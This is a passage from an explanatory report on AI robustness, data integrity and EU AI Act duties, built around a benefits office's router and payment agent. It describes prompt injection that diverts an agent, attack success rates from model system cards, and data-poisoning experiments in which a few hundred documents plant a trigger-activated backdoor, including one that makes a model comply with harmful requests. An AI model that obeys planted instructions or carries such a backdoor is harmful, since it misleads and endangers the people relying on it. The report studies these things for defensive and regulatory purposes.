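Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for this method. If the winning answer has a probability of at least *p*, which must be above one half, no change to the page smaller than

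$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the vote. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a bell curve lies. For *p* = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius *R* is about 1.16.

The formula is derived from the worst case for the router. Suppose 99% of the noisy copies get the answer "urgent". The opponent gains most if all the pages that get the other answer lie beyond a flat boundary and the change moves the page straight toward it. Since only 1% of the noise crosses that boundary, it must be 2.33σ away. The opponent must therefore move the page by 2.33σ before half of the copies fall on the wrong side. Any other arrangement of the router's mistakes would require at least as large a move.

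The radius is a distance in the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The attack on the linear router, 1,000 shifts of 0.01, has a length of only 0.32, so a certificate with a radius of 1.16 would rule it out. But turning 1,000 white pixels black, as a few pasted words might do, has a length of about 32. The certificate therefore guarantees nothing against the broker, or against anyone who rotates the page slightly, because rotation moves the edge of every letter. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes, as well as a series of negative results about smoothing.

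The certificate also has a statistical limit, because the office can only estimate *p* from a finite number of noisy copies. If all of 1,000 copies get the same answer, the office can be 99.9% confident only that *p* is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. To certify a larger radius, it must run more copies or add more noise, and too much noise makes the page unreadable.

A certificate also does not show that an answer is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) considers altered inputs for which a smoothed network gives a wrong answer that is certified as stable. An office that accepted every page with a large radius could accept a manipulated page because its radius was large. In a test with known labels, developers can count only the answers that are both correct and certified. By this measure, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet for changes shorter than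 0.5, the length of a change that shifts one colour value of one pixel by half its range. That figure is a lower limit on worst-case accuracy for those changes, while a score from a search such as AutoAttack is an upper limit.

### Why language models follow planted instructions

Suppose the office replaces its router with an AI agent built on a language model. The agent reads each letter, looks up the applicant's record and can issue an emergency payment. Someone may now try prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a letter to divert the agent from its task.

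The weakness arises because a language model receives the office's instructions and the applicant's letter as a single sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where the letter begins and train the model to treat what follows as information, but the model only learns a tendency to do so. A well-written database program, by contrast, keeps commands and data separate, so text typed into the surname field is not run as a command.

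A strict rule against following anything in a letter would not work, because honest letters often contain requests. An applicant may ask the office to phone after three o'clock or to reply in large print, and a useful agent should comply. The model has to work out from the letter's meaning which requests the applicant is entitled to make. Two letters that differ by one word can need opposite treatment, so the fixed safety radius that smoothing provides has no obvious equivalent here.

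### Measured success rates

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a document on the model's capabilities and safety tests, covers two kinds of attack. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, in a direct attack a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. An indirect attack, the kind that threatens the office's agent, reaches the model through a tool, for example in an email or a file.

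VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reported figures for Claude Fable 5.

| Model | Test conditions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks written by an AI attacker | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks, average | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
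| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |

The two companies used different tests, so the table can't show whose models are safer. The figures don't measure the chance of a breach in a real office, which also depends on how many people attempt one and what the agent can do. Both companies have since released newer models.

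How well a system resists deception depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, nearly one attack in five succeeded on the first attempt. A supplier who quoted only the coding result to the benefits office would be giving it accurate but almost useless information.

Repetition matters nearly as much. If attempts succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 17.8% per attempt, ten attempts would give 86%. The measured rate for Opus 4.6 was lower than that even after 200 attempts, so the attempts were not independent. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed all 200 times in others. An opponent who can send 200 letters will still usually succeed, and the added safeguards lowered the success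 rate after 200 attempts by only about a quarter.

Newer models seem to resist attacks better. The attack success rate on the coding test was four-fifths lower for Fable 5 than for Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is more robust to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. However, the card also describes both models' overall vulnerability to malicious attacks on agents as broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, so the improvement on the coding test should not be taken as a general one.

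### Testing with attackers who adapt

Many published defences worked against existing attacks but failed when testers designed attacks with the defence in mind. A defence may only make it harder for a standard attack program to find a change to the input that causes an error. The test score then improves even though such a change still exists, and an opponent who knows about the defence will look for it in another way.

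A system's robustness score can change substantially depending only on how thoroughly an attack searches for inputs that fool it. Mądry and colleagues hardened a network that reads handwritten digits, and its accuracy was 95.6% under a quick one-step attack but 89.3% under a long search from 20 starting points. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one ImageNet model scored 48.4% under a single type of attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack on the same 1,000 photographs. Both higher figures are correct, but a buyer who relied on either would overestimate the system's robustness.

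An evaluation should give the testers a full description of the defence, and enough time and attempts to work around it. Evaluators should report how much effort the testers spent, because "2% of attacks succeeded" means little unless the reader knows whether they tried once or 200 times. A fixed list of known attacks is useful for checking that an update has not reopened an old weakness, but it can't show how the system will cope with somebody who has studied it.

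Laboratories have begun to automate adversarial testing. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, by having it practise against other models, and TechRepublic reports that it generated the direct attacks in the GPT-5.6 tests. An automated attacker can make far more attempts than a human team, but it may miss the same weaknesses as its developers, which is a good reason to let outsiders test the system as well.

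A defence that skilled testers eventually beat may still be worth having. If a broker earns £100 from each client who jumps the queue, but needs a month of specialist work to find a phrase that moves clients up, most brokers won't try. This protection disappears once somebody publishes the phrase, so the office has to be able to change its defences quickly.

### Limiting what a successful attack can do

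If some attacks will succeed, the office can design its system so that they do little damage. Engineers usually combine several layers of protection, and the most dependable ones are outside the model, in ordinary software that instructions in a letter cannot override.

The first layer is limited permissions. While the agent works on a letter, it can open only that applicant's record. It cannot change bank details, and the payment program rejects anything above £200 per application. If the agent handles 50 applications a day, planted instructions can make it pay out at most £10,000 a day, even if every letter contains them and every attempt works. The office can halve that sum by halving the cap, although some families in real need will then have to wait for a clerk.

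Separating trusted from untrusted content takes more work. One model, with no access to records or payments, reads a letter and fills in a fixed form: weeks of rent arrears, food in the house (yes or no), preferred language. Ordinary software checks that each entry is of the right type. A second model, which can act, receives the completed form but never the letter. Instructions planted in the letter can still corrupt the entries, but they cannot reach the second model as sentences. Every free-text box designers add weakens this protection, but without such boxes the agent loses details such as a request to phone after three.

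For consequential actions, the office can also require a clerk's confirmation. The clerk should see the actual payee and amount, taken directly from the payment program, because instructions that altered the payment could also alter a summary written by the agent. If 3.77% of attacks get past the model and clerks independently overlook one bad payment in ten, 0.38% of attacks succeed. The two failures may well not be independent, since a letter that fools the model may also look convincing to a person. A clerk who approves 200 correct payments in a row will also probably stop reading them, so confirmation works best when limited to the few actions that are hard to undo.

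### Is full robustness attainable?

There are serious reasons to think that developers will never make a model fully robust to deception. Hornischer's proof rules out a fixed safety margin around every possible input. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of models of different sizes on CIFAR-10. Extrapolating from the results, they predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% however much computing power developers used. Reaching that level would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced AI chips. For language models, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* found that attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders gained from adversarial training, in every model studied.

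The 90% ceiling is less damning than it looks because people also misread many of the altered photographs. Three members of the research team examined the 2,629 that had fooled their best network. If people would correctly label every picture the network got right, the three members' average accuracy on the whole test would be about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues, who also used GPT-4's answers, judged that 727 of the photographs no longer clearly matched their labels. In those cases the attack had changed the picture's content, and a network that kept its old answer would arguably have been wrong. Excluding them raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. Three colleagues are a very small sample, but the result suggests that part of the remaining gap comes from how researchers define an allowed change.

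Other evidence also suggests that robustness could improve. Wang and colleagues found that robustness on ImageNet did not level off as they increased the size of their models and datasets. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* raises the possibility that larger models with adversarial training will favour the defender in the long run. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a large enough network can in principle represent a function that resists small changes to its input, so the difficulty may be in training it. Full robustness is still not close, however, and an office choosing software now should assume that a determined opponent will sometimes succeed.

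The practical reply is that the office doesn't need full robustness if it can limit the harm. This is convincing for the payment agent, because the £10,000 ceiling holds no matter how many attacks the model resists, and anyone can check it by reading the payment program's settings.

The argument is weaker for the router, because the harm comes from sending applications to the urgent queue, which the office must allow the router to do. Suppose the urgent team normally gets 30 applications a day and the broker adds 60 that don't belong there. At five minutes each, reading them all takes seven and a half hours instead of two and a half, and a family at the back of the queue waits three times as long. A clerk can shorten that wait by skimming new applications and moving those that clearly don't belong, and may notice that 60 letters share a sentence. This check limits the damage from false alarms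 but doesn't help when somebody has altered an urgent application to look ordinary, because the urgent team never sees it.

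## Data quality, data integrity and data security

Developers trained the benefits office's router on some past applications and tested it on others, so faulty records can make the router worse, make its test score wrong, or both. The Council of Europe's explanatory report lists data quality, data integrity and data security among the "functional prerequisites" of reliability. Data quality is how accurate, complete, current and representative the data are for their purpose. Data integrity is the assurance that nobody has altered them without authority, and data security is their protection against unauthorised access, change or loss. An archive that clerks mislabelled and then locked away unaltered has good integrity and security but poor quality.

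### Wrong labels

A label is the answer that developers treat as correct, which here is usually the queue that a clerk once chose. Random mistakes in training labels often do little harm because correct labels outnumber them. Suppose 11 training pages are nearly identical and each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Most of the 11 labels will be wrong in only about one such group in 3,400, so a model that follows the majority will nearly always learn the right answer, although a large enough model may memorise the wrong labels instead. Errors caused by clerks' habits don't cancel out. If clerks used to leave handwritten applications in the ordinary queue because those took longer to read, the router will learn to do the same.

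Wrong labels in the test data distort the evidence about the router, even if the router itself is good. Let *a* be its true accuracy and *e* the share of test labels that somebody has flipped at random between the two queues. The router scores a point when it is right and the label is intact, or when it is wrong and the label is wrong too:

$$\text{measured accuracy}=a(1-e)+(1-a)e=e+(1-2e)\,a.$$

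If the router is truly 95% accurate and 5% of the labels are flipped, measured accuracy is 90.25% + 0.25% = 90.5%. A perfect router would score 95%. Adding more test pages with the same label error rate only narrows the margin of error around the wrong figure.

Such random errors lower the router's measured accuracy and also make it look more stable in a robustness test than it is. The formula multiplies every difference in accuracy by 1 − 2*e*, which is 0.9 here. If blur lowers true accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, the measured drop is 2.9 points, and the router passes a test that allows a drop of three points, though it should fail.

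Measured recall falls far more when urgent cases are rare. Of 1,000 test applications, 50 are urgent. Flipping 5% of the labels mislabels about 47 ordinary applications as urgent, so roughly half of the 95 applications labelled urgent are not urgent. The original router, which finds 20 of the 50 truly urgent applications, would appear to have a recall of 21% instead of 40%, and even a perfect router would appear to have a recall of about 50%.

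Random errors in the test labels lower the router's score, but the score rises if the router has learned the same errors from the clerks who labelled the test data. If 5% of test labels are wrong and the router makes exactly the same mistakes, it scores 100% although its true accuracy is 95%.

Label errors are common in well-known tests. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged suspicious labels, and people then checked them. By its estimate, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. Larger networks reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, which suggests that many of the errors follow patterns a model can learn. Newer tests have similar faults, such as the errors in τ-bench's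 airline tasks.

Clerks can find wrong labels with the least work by rechecking the cases where the router's answer differs from the label. In the 5% example, the two differ on about 95 of 1,000 applications, and in half of those the label is wrong. Rechecking only these 95 will bring measured accuracy to about 95.25%, very close to the true figure. But this method can't find wrong labels that match the router's answer. To find those, clerks have to relabel a random sample without seeing either the old label or the router's answer.

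### Missing, outdated and unrepresentative records

Incomplete data do the most harm when the gaps follow a pattern. Tenants close to eviction may leave the box for rent arrears blank because they have stopped opening their landlord's letters. If the software treats a blank as zero, some of the most urgent applications will look like the least urgent. The office can detect this by comparing the eventual outcomes of applicants who left the box blank with those of the other applicants. It can prevent the error by recording blanks as "unknown" and phoning the applicants.

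Whole cases can also be missing. People who gave up halfway through the form never enter the archive, so inspecting the archive will not reveal them. The office needs to compare it with an outside source, such as court records of evictions.

Data that were correct when entered can become outdated. If the router reads rent arrears from a file that the housing department sends every two months, a tenant who has missed several weeks' rent since the last file will appear to have no arrears. Putting a date on every entry lets the software reject old ones. Labels can also become outdated, for example when a change in the law moves some applications to another queue.

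Representative data contain the kinds of cases that the system will meet, in enough numbers to learn from and to test. A sample that copies the real mix may contain too few of the rare cases. If 1% of applications are in Bengali, a test set of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. If the router gets eight of those ten right, its true accuracy on Bengali applications could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. With 400 such applications and the same 80% score, the margin shrinks to about four points either way. The office should therefore collect more Bengali applications than a proportional sample would contain, and give each one less weight when it calculates overall accuracy.

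Standards offer a common vocabulary for these faults. The first part of ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), the ISO/IEC 5259 series, explains the terms. The second covers ways of measuring data quality and the inherent characteristics of data, including accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility and "currentness". The third sets requirements for managing data quality but, as ISO (2024) states in its scope, defines no detailed process, methods or metrics. A supplier that follows only this part has shown that it manages data quality, which is weaker evidence about the data itself than a count of wrong labels. The fourth covers processes, including how organisations label training data.

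### Article 10 of the EU's AI Act

European law turns some of these ideas into duties for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 10*, as amended in July 2026, the data that developers use to train, validate and test a system must suit its purpose and be "sufficiently representative". Developers must keep errors and gaps out of the data "to the best extent possible", again judged by that purpose. The data must also reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A router trained only on applications from a wealthy city might therefore be unsuitable for a rural office, even if its data are clean.

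The official summary above the article is stricter than the law. It leaves out "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", so it seems to require error-free data. It also applies the requirements to all datasets used in high-risk systems, although the article covers only the test data when a system involves no training. The summary is not binding, but suppliers who relied on it would misunderstand their own duties.

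Like the convention's Article 12, the article leaves it to others to set an acceptable error rate, but it requires much more of developers. They must examine where data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what the data are supposed to measure, and which gaps remain. They must also look for biases, especially where a system's outputs affect its future inputs. This applies to any office that retrains its router on the router's own decisions, because an urgent application that the router missed would become a training example of an ordinary one.

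To check for bias, developers may need sensitive data that they would normally have to avoid. For example, they cannot tell whether a router works worse for disabled applicants without knowing who is disabled. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, which the amendment added, exceptionally allows them to process such data as far as is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system.

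Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, divided the Act's provisions on high-risk systems into 87 requirements. They judged that only 27 directly address risks specific to AI, 11 of them in Article 10, more than in any other article. They found that none of the 27 explicitly addresses distribution shift. The four people who classified the requirements all had backgrounds in AI engineering and research and worked at the same institution, so lawyers might classify them differently.

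These duties do not apply yet. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the amended start dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay was partly to give companies time to obtain the necessary standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, a draft from the European standards bodies, defines metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness.

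### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns. Some attacks make the model worse in general, and others change its answers for one category of cases. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary testing will miss a backdoor because the test inputs don't contain the trigger.

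An attacker can sometimes corrupt training data without breaking into the system. If the claims broker's letters reach the urgent queue and a hurried clerk leaves them there, the archive records them as urgent. A router retrained on that archive learns to associate the broker's phrases with urgency.

The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested an earlier assumption among researchers that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of a language model's training text in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they learn from more text. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text.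 Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The team also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, training 72 models in all.

They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly damaged text. At the end of training with 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough for any of them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a more than twentyfold difference that had little effect on the result.

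A likely reason is that the trigger rarely appears in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to undo what the model learns from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

The attack only made the models produce gibberish after one phrase, and they otherwise behaved normally. In a second experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. The results from fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model, were more worrying. There, the trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

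Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training would survive the safety training that developers normally add, and today's leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting their text into a training set, since anyone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer. The study gives good reason to measure poisoning by the number of documents rather than their percentage of the training data, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages are enough to take over a commercial model.

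These experiments weaken one piece of official advice. *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. In the experiments, more than twenty times as much clean text did not prevent the backdoor. Further training on clean text after the poisoning did slowly weaken the language switch, so the advice may still have some value, but an office shouldn't rely on it.

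False statements in training data can be as harmful as hidden triggers. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing 0.001% of the words and word fragments in a training set with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models still matched clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a hospital relying only on those scores would have missed the problem. Checking the models' outputs against a structured database of medical knowledge caught about 92% of the harmful content.

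Detecting poisoned data before training is also difficult. A program can remove unusual examples, but a well-made false statement looks like any other sentence. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries and updated in March 2026, recommends storing outside data on an isolated system and testing them before use. It also suggests training several models on different parts of the data and investigating any that behaves differently. This may reveal a poisoned batch, but it costs several times as much as training one model. If the attacker has spread the poison evenly, all the models may behave alike.

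The NSA's advice on telling poisoning from drift also needs to be applied with care. The agency considers gradual changes in performance more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. But a redesigned form would cause an abrupt fall in the router's accuracy without any attacker, and a backdoor causes no change until somebody uses the trigger.

### What a hash can prove

To detect tampering, the office can record a cryptographic hash of its training archive, which is a short code that a program calculates from the file. Changing a single letter produces a completely different code, and with a modern method nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same code. If the office recalculates the code before training and gets the original result, the archive is unchanged.

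An intruder who can replace both the archive and the recorded code can defeat this check. To prevent this, the archivist can digitally sign the code with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but the intruder can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. The same method works for a finished model, so the office can check that the file it installs is the one its supplier tested.

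Provenance records also show where each item came from, who changed it and when. The NSA recommends a signed record that lets people add entries but not remove them, with each revision signed by the person who made it. If the office finds that a temporary clerk mislabelled applications for a month, it can use the record to find them all and retrain the model without them.

Signatures and hashes do not make data true. If a clerk puts an urgent application in the ordinary queue and the archivist signs the file that evening, the file will pass signature checks with the mistake in it for as long as the archive exists. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that a hash verifies data only against their source and does not cover changes made before publication.

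How useful a hash is for web data depends greatly on when it is calculated. The NSA describes three kinds of collection, each with its own weakness.

| Collection | How an attacker can corrupt it | Does a hash help? | Another defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of links to images, such as COYO-700M | By taking over expired websites on the list | Yes, if the list's compilers recorded one for each item | Compilers recheck the links regularly |
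| Snapshots of sites that the public edits, such as Wikipedia | By making false edits just before a snapshot | No, because the snapshot already contains the edit | Editors review changes before release |
| General crawls of the web | By publishing or changing a page | No, because there is no approved original | Developers use only what many sites agree on |

According to the NSA, an attacker could buy control of enough of some link collections to attack them for about $1,000, and for as little as $60 for COYO-700M. The NSA also cites an estimate that false edits could affect up to 6.5% of a Wikipedia snapshot. Checking whether websites agree is only a partial defence against the third kind, since websites copy one another's mistakes.

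### Access, suppliers and changing sources

Data security starts with deciding who may read, change and delete each file. Clerks need to read applications, but few need to change old labels. The developers who train the router should not be able to edit the test set. Encryption protects stolen copies, and backups protect against loss. The office can detect misuse by logging every access and investigating unusual ones, such as a clerk's download of the whole archive at night.

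Unauthorised changes affect performance directly, but theft usually doesn't. Copying a router's training data seriously breaches the applicants' privacy but leaves the router working just as well. Theft can still help a later attack, because the broker could use stolen applications to train a substitute router and practise on it. A stolen test set is also worthless as evidence once a supplier has trained on it.

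The office rarely controls the whole supply chain. It may buy a router from a company that adapted a model from a second company, which bought data from a third. A fault at the start can pass to everyone downstream. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) includes models and the systems that move data in and out of them in this chain, and argues that different risks call for different protections. A model file, for instance, can contain malicious code that runs when somebody opens it. The Australian guidance therefore recommends file formats that store only a model's numbers.

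The NSA advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's data and models are free from "known" compromised data. A supplier who has never looked for poisoned data knows of none and can sign the certificate honestly, so the buyer should also ask what checks the supplier made and what they found. The Australian guidance recommends a list of a system's components, including the sources of its training data. This list would at least let the office find out quickly whether a newly discovered fault affects its router.

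An AI agent that looks things up is also vulnerable to changes in its sources. Suppose the office's agent searches an online handbook for the current rules before it answers an applicant. After developers have tested the agent, an editor mistypes the arrears threshold as two months instead of one. The model is unchanged and its signature is still valid, but the agent now gives wrong answers about every application with arrears between one and two months. An intruder could make the same change on purpose, or insert instructions for the agent.

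The NSA calls for renewed testing each time new data or user feedback enters the model. Edits to the handbook arguably fall outside that wording because the model stays the same, but they can change the agent's answers as much as retraining would. The office should restrict who can edit the handbook, keep every version, and record which version the agent used for each answer. After each edit, it can rerun a fixed set of questions. Freezing the handbook would protect its integrity but let it go out of date, and the agent would be consistently wrong after the next change in the law.

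### Are good data really a prerequisite?

Strictly speaking, a prerequisite is something a system cannot work without. Some failures do result directly from bad data. A router that has learned clerks' old habits, treats blanks as zero or contains a backdoor is behaving as it was trained to, and the agent with the mistyped handbook would have answered correctly if the handbook had been accurate.

Other failures remain even if the data are perfect. The broker can still design a letter that fools the router, and the clues the router relies on still depend partly on chance because of underspecification. Archived data can't reflect laws that parliament hasn't passed yet. Perfect data also don't help if the office trains the router for the wrong goal, such as predicting which applications clerks will finish fastest.

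AI systems can also tolerate many flaws in their training data. Correct labels often outweigh random errors, and some developers deliberately add noise to the data, a technique called noise augmentation. This tolerance depends on the kind of flaw. A model may cope with thousands of scattered mistakes and still learn a backdoor from 250 documents that all contain the same pattern.

Test data leave less room for error than training data. If the office knows that somebody flipped 5% of its test labels at random, it can reverse the formula and recover the true accuracy, (0.905 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 95%. It can't do this if it doesn't know the error rate or if the errors follow a pattern. A router trained on poor data may still work well, but the office needs sound test data to find out. Calling good data a "prerequisite" is therefore about right for justified trust but too strong for performance.

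## Testing, standards and assurance

With sound test data, the benefits office can find out how well its router works, but claimants and auditors also need a reason to believe the result. That takes several steps: a law imposes a duty, a technical standard makes the duty testable, testers run the test, the supplier documents the outcome, an outsider checks it, and someone publishes it. The EU's AI Act provides for most of these steps, though some are still missing in practice.

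### Article 15 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk uses include some in education, employment and access to services, so a system that routes benefit applications would probably count. This duty falls on the supplier, whereas the convention's Article 12 only obliges states to promote reliability.

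The Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than engineers do. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that its robustness requirement covers unintentional causes of failure and its cybersecurity requirement covers deliberate ones. On that reading, a dusty scanner or a redesigned form falls under robustness, and the claims broker's letter falls under cybersecurity. The split may cause confusion, because the EU's older Cybersecurity Act also covers accidental threats, and a certificate under that law can count as compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

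Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical thresholds. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but this can't mean making them so cautious that they are useless, as a document router would be if it avoided misreading pages by passing every one to a clerk.

Under the article, suppliers may achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, such as a clerk who takes over unreadable pages. Their instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used, and Article 13, on transparency, requires the instructions to cover robustness too. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Tamponi and colleagues take this requirement as an acknowledgement that these are still lacking.

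Nolte and colleagues also point out that the Act does not define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance, and that it regulates whole systems, while researchers mostly test models. A model that reads blurred pages perfectly is little help if the scanner cuts off the box for rent arrears.

### When the duty applies

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published a postponement in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Article 15, like the data rules in Article 10, now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as access to public services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Legislators cited delays in preparing standards,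 issuing guidance and setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

The rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption covers a whole type of system, so a supplier that sells one copy of a router in November 2027 can keep selling the same model to benefits offices until August 2030 without meeting Article 15. Credit-scoring software sold to a bank on the same terms has no final deadline for compliance.

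This arrangement gives suppliers a reason to leave old designs unchanged, even when retraining would make a system more robust. It also has the same gap as the convention's testing clause. A redesigned form changes the router's inputs but not its design, so the exemption continues.

### How far the European standards have got

Technical standards are supposed to fill in what Article 15 leaves open. A European standard becomes "harmonised" once the Commission accepts it, and authorities then presume that a supplier who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Suppliers may ignore the standard, but they must then demonstrate compliance another way.

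The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are well behind schedule. According to a Council of the European Union document, their deadline has moved from April 2025 to August 2026. In October 2025 they adopted an exceptional fast track, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025). If the public consultation on a draft has a positive outcome, they skip the final vote and deal with any comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the decision could undermine consensus. Under the fast track, the first edition may also contain faults that commenters have already identified, and suppliers could still rely on that edition if the Commission accepts it.

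As of July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed the standard on quality management systems, EN 18286, as published and those on cybersecurity, datasets, bias and risk management as still in development. EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, so a supplier can follow it without learning how much blur a router should withstand.

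The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is fairly advanced. The German standards body, DIN (2026), took public comments on it until 15 July. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft covers threats including data poisoning and adversarial examples, and offers "objective criteria" for decisions about technical solutions.

The robustness standard is harder to trace. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists a draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, whose comment period closed on 6 January 2026. By July, the Luxembourg sheet listed a transparency standard under that number and had no European robustness standard among its "major" items. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a draft for January 2027 that has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but an abstract about transparency. The committee seems to have reorganised the series, and these listings do not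 show what happened to the robustness requirements.

Many standards also cost money to read. DIN charges at least €149.80 for the cybersecurity draft. Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright restricts access to standards, so researchers often use other definitions of robustness. A charity that advises claimants would have to pay to read the standards a router's supplier claims to have complied with.

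### What ISO/IEC 24029 offers

The international series ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, is further along. Its first part is the 2021 technical report that defines robustness as performance "under any circumstances". Tamponi and colleagues describe it as the only international robustness standard that the European bodies had adopted by late 2025. The report distinguishes three kinds of method.

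Statistical methods compare a system's performance on perturbed inputs with its performance on an unperturbed reference set. The system is robust in this sense if the drop in performance is limited. Blur tests and retention ratios for noisy images work this way.

Formal methods prove that no perturbation of a stated kind can change an answer. Take again the linear router with 1,000 inputs and weights averaging 0.1 in absolute size. If each input can change by at most 0.005, the score can move by at most

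$$0.005\times\sum_{i=1}^{1000}|w_i| = 0.005\times 1{,}000\times 0.1 = 0.5.$$

A page with a score of 0.6 therefore stays in the urgent queue whatever combination of changes occurs. A tester would have to try 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations to establish the same thing by moving every input up or down by the full amount. In a deep network, the analyst has to carry such ranges through many layers, and they tend to become too wide to prove anything. Exact calculations can take impossibly long. The proof also covers only the specified changes, so it offers no assurance about a redesigned form.

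Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. The office might run the router alongside its clerks for a month and ask experienced caseworkers to examine every case where the two disagree. This can reveal problems that nobody planned to test for, but two caseworkers may judge the same result differently.

According to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, the second part of the series explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods. Tamponi and colleagues expect the planned third part to add tests and metrics, including methods for assessing adversarial robustness and distribution shift. These would be useful because a blur test misses both the broker and the redesigned form. But the series covers only neural networks, so it would not apply to a router built from decision trees.

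### General or specialised standards?

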